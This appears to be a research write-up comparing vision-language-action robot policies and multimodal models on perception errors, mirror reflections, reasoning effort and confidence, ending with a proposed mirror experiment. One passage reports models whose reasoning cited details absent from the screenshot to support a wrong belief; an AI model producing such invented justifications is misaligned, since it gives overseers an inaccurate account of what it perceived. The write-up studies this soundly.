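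Training on robot data can also make up for a model's smaller size. On LIBERO-Plus, Zhou and colleagues measured a score of 83.5% for GPT-6 Astra. π0.5, which has a few billion parameters and extensive robot training, has a reported score of 83.9%. On a humanoid robot with multi-fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra scored 19.0%, while the best trained policy scored 60.5%.

More robot data does not always help, however. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on a VLA's data and training methods. Its VLM stayed at 2 billion parameters, so the study does not test the effect of model size. Combining recordings from different robots often lowered performance, because the robots differ in their joints, cameras and commands.

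The table shows average success on LIBERO after training on a few demonstrations per task, with movements expressed relative to the gripper.

| VLM during training | Without earlier robot training | With earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| Adjusted along with the rest | 81.9% | 84.5% |

A VLM trained on pictures and text leaves a clear gap until training adapts it to the robot. Even with that adaptation, the effect of earlier robot training varied by suite, raising success by 12.2 points on the Goal suite but lowering it by 3.0 points on the Object suite. These are success rates in familiar scenes, so they don't measure how often each version misjudged an object's position.

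Pretraining may also make a policy more sensitive to faulty input. In Rasool and colleagues' depth tests, holes in the depth data reduced performance most for the policies with pretrained image encoders.

### More reasoning often fails to correct a misread image

Kelly and colleagues compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, which roughly sets how much text a model generates before it answers. The table shows the scores for Gemini 4 Carbon.

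| Questions | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

If the model misreads an object's position, further reasoning starts from the same mistake. Of the 18 models' wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception, and 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. However, images accompany 58% of the questions, so one would expect most errors to involve them. Kelly and colleagues also built the benchmark from questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed.

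*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgments about pictures, supports the same conclusion. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors in visual perception and only 5% were errors in abstract reasoning. In most of the rest, the model failed to infer something the picture only implied, such as a hidden quantity or a person's intent.

On TuringSpace, extra reasoning had a much larger effect on some models. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6%. Many of these puzzles require rotating an object mentally or planning several moves, so reasoning can help more than it can with a question about what a picture shows. A robot task can involve both planning and perception, so reasoning might help a robot plan a path around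 a bottle even if it doesn't help the robot notice a glass.

Reasoning can also introduce errors. When Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers, the models corrected some mistakes but changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

### Looking again between movements

The way a model controls the robot can matter as much as the choice of model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* tested GPT-6 Astra alone and combined with π0.5. On ten RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 episodes alone and 24 with π0.5. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark made up mostly of picking and placing, it succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes alone and 46 with π0.5, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18.

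An agentic policy can also recover from a misleading image. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested GPT-6 Astra on eight pick-up scenes that it normally solved. Mirroring the images left to right puts every object on the wrong side, so a policy that planned its whole reach from one image would probably miss. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in 6 of the 8 scenes. With the robot's coordinate axes reversed instead, it succeeded in 4, and in one of those it reported during the run that it had mixed up forward and back. These counts are rough, with only eight trials per condition, and the model received both new images and position readings, so it is unclear which exposed the error.

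This makes the result of *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's performance dropped the least, but it could also look again after every movement, so it may have aimed at reflections as often as the other models did and corrected more of those attempts.

New images do not guarantee a correction, though. In the TuringSpace tasks that require a series of moves, models receive a new screenshot after each move, but misreading the screen still caused 85 of the 129 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

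### Are the remaining errors more confident?

A more accurate model's errors can have higher average confidence even if model size has no effect on confidence. Suppose two models are tested on 15 mirror scenes, 10 with a dim reflection and 5 with a sharp one, and both models' confidence is 0.5 in the dim scenes and 0.9 in the sharp ones. The small model mistakenly reaches for the reflection in all 15, so its average confidence when wrong is 0.63. The large model makes this error only in the 5 sharp scenes, so its average is 0.9. A fair comparison has to use scenes that both models get wrong.

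Agreement among a model's repeated answers gives a rough measure of its confidence without relying on self-reported confidence, although the answers, like sampled actions, can all contain the same mistake. Kelly and colleagues' scores imply the following rates.

| Model | At least one of four answers wrong | All four wrong | All four wrong, as a share of questions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
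| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.4% | 16.4% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.1% | 14.6% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23.7% | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.2% | 3.0% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.5% | 2.1% | 84% |

The last row supports the worry about confident errors. GPT-6.2 Astra seldom fails, but when it does, it usually fails every time, so repeating the question would expose few of its mistakes. However, its 84% is based on only about 14 questions, and the other models show no steady trend. The third column matters more to someone who relies on repeated answers, because it gives the maximum share of questions where all four attempts could agree on a wrong answer. That maximum is 2.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On this benchmark, the stronger models make fewer errors that repetition would miss, even if a larger share of their errors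 is consistent. The figures combine text and image questions and count a few refusals and cut-off answers as wrong.

How often wrong answers are hedged varies by developer. Claude models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's models in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second model labelled fewer of the same answers as hedged, but the developers ranked in the same order. Kelly and colleagues labelled only wrong answers, so Claude models may hedge just as often when they are right, in which case hedging would not help detect errors.

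Questions with a false premise test whether a model notices that it was told something untrue. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail. Three of four people also accepted a false premise, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. For a robot, "pick up the second cup" has a false premise if the second cup is a reflection. The 8% combines all 18 models, so it doesn't show whether larger ones are less easily misled.

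Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, whose full reasoning is open to inspection. They traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The belief appeared within the first two steps in 68% of attempts. The models questioned it in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. Their reasoning included a detail that was not in the screenshot and that appeared to support the mistake in 74% of attempts.

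These invented details appeared in 58% of the attempts with the shortest reasoning and 85% of those with the longest. A longer text has more room for at least one invention, and harder puzzles probably lead to both longer reasoning and more confusion, so the difference does not necessarily mean that more reasoning makes a model defend its errors. The study covers only failures, so it is unclear how often the models invent details before reaching a correct answer. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a detailed written explanation from an agentic policy as evidence that the policy has perceived the scene correctly.

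Leet and colleagues' robot tests provide the best argument that stronger models handle uncertainty better. The gripper's opening looked almost the same when it held the thin wall of a bowl as when it held nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to see whether the bowl came with it. The weaker ones often mistook a secure grasp for an empty one and wasted actions on grasping again. All five stronger models completed the bowl-stacking task in at least 70% of trials, and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. Checking an ambiguous reading before relying on it is useful whatever confidence the models would have reported.

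MIRA-Bench may already contain some of the missing data on confidence. Yin and colleagues instructed each of their ten models to return an answer, a confidence and a brief explanation, but the main paper analyses only the answers. If the team kept the full responses, anyone with access could calculate each model's calibration error and AUROC, and compare how confident GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B were about reflections that both took for real objects. A lower error rate would be weak evidence of better calibration, since Zollo and Zemel found that calibration did not reliably follow success rate in VLAs.

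### An experiment to separate the causes

Wang and colleagues' VLA would be a good starting point for testing the effect of model size. Its VLM is the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5, which also comes in larger sizes. A team could build the same policy with several of these VLMs and train each on the same demonstrations, with the same cameras and image resolution. The action module has as many layers as the VLM, so a deeper VLM would also require a deeper action module. The team would need to either choose VLMs with the same number of layers or measure the effect of a deeper action module separately.

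An experiment could test whether GPT-6 Astra's advantage in front of mirrors comes from looking again by keeping the model fixed and changing only the feedback. In one condition, the model receives a single set of images and must commit to a complete reach, including the point where the gripper closes. In the other, it works as usual. If the model with only one look aims at the reflection about as often as a VLA does, most of its advantage comes from correction. If it already aims at the real cup, the advantage comes from the model itself. Running both conditions at low and high reasoning effort would show how much the extra reasoning contributes.

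1. Photograph or render about 200 scenes with a mirror, and the same scenes with a matte panel in its place. By the formula from the glass tests, about 200 scenes per model are enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%.
2. For each scene, record the first point at which the policy plans to close the gripper, before the arm moves. For an agentic policy, request the coordinates of that point first, because its opening command may be only part of the approach.
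3. Classify the planned points as in the mirror test, counting aims at the reflection separately from other misses.
4. Compute 20 plans per scene with different random noise, and record how many aim at the reflection. With an agentic policy, repeat the request 20 times and collect a stated confidence each time.
5. Set an alarm threshold for each model on ordinary scenes, so that every model has the same rate of false alarms. Then count the aims at the reflection that raise no alarm.
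6. Compare confidence between models only on the scenes where both aim at the reflection.

Steps 2 to 6 don't require the robot to move, so a team could run them on every size of a model in a few days. A smaller set of trials with a moving robot should follow, because a policy that aims correctly from a still image may drift towards the reflection as the arm approaches and the wrist camera's view changes.
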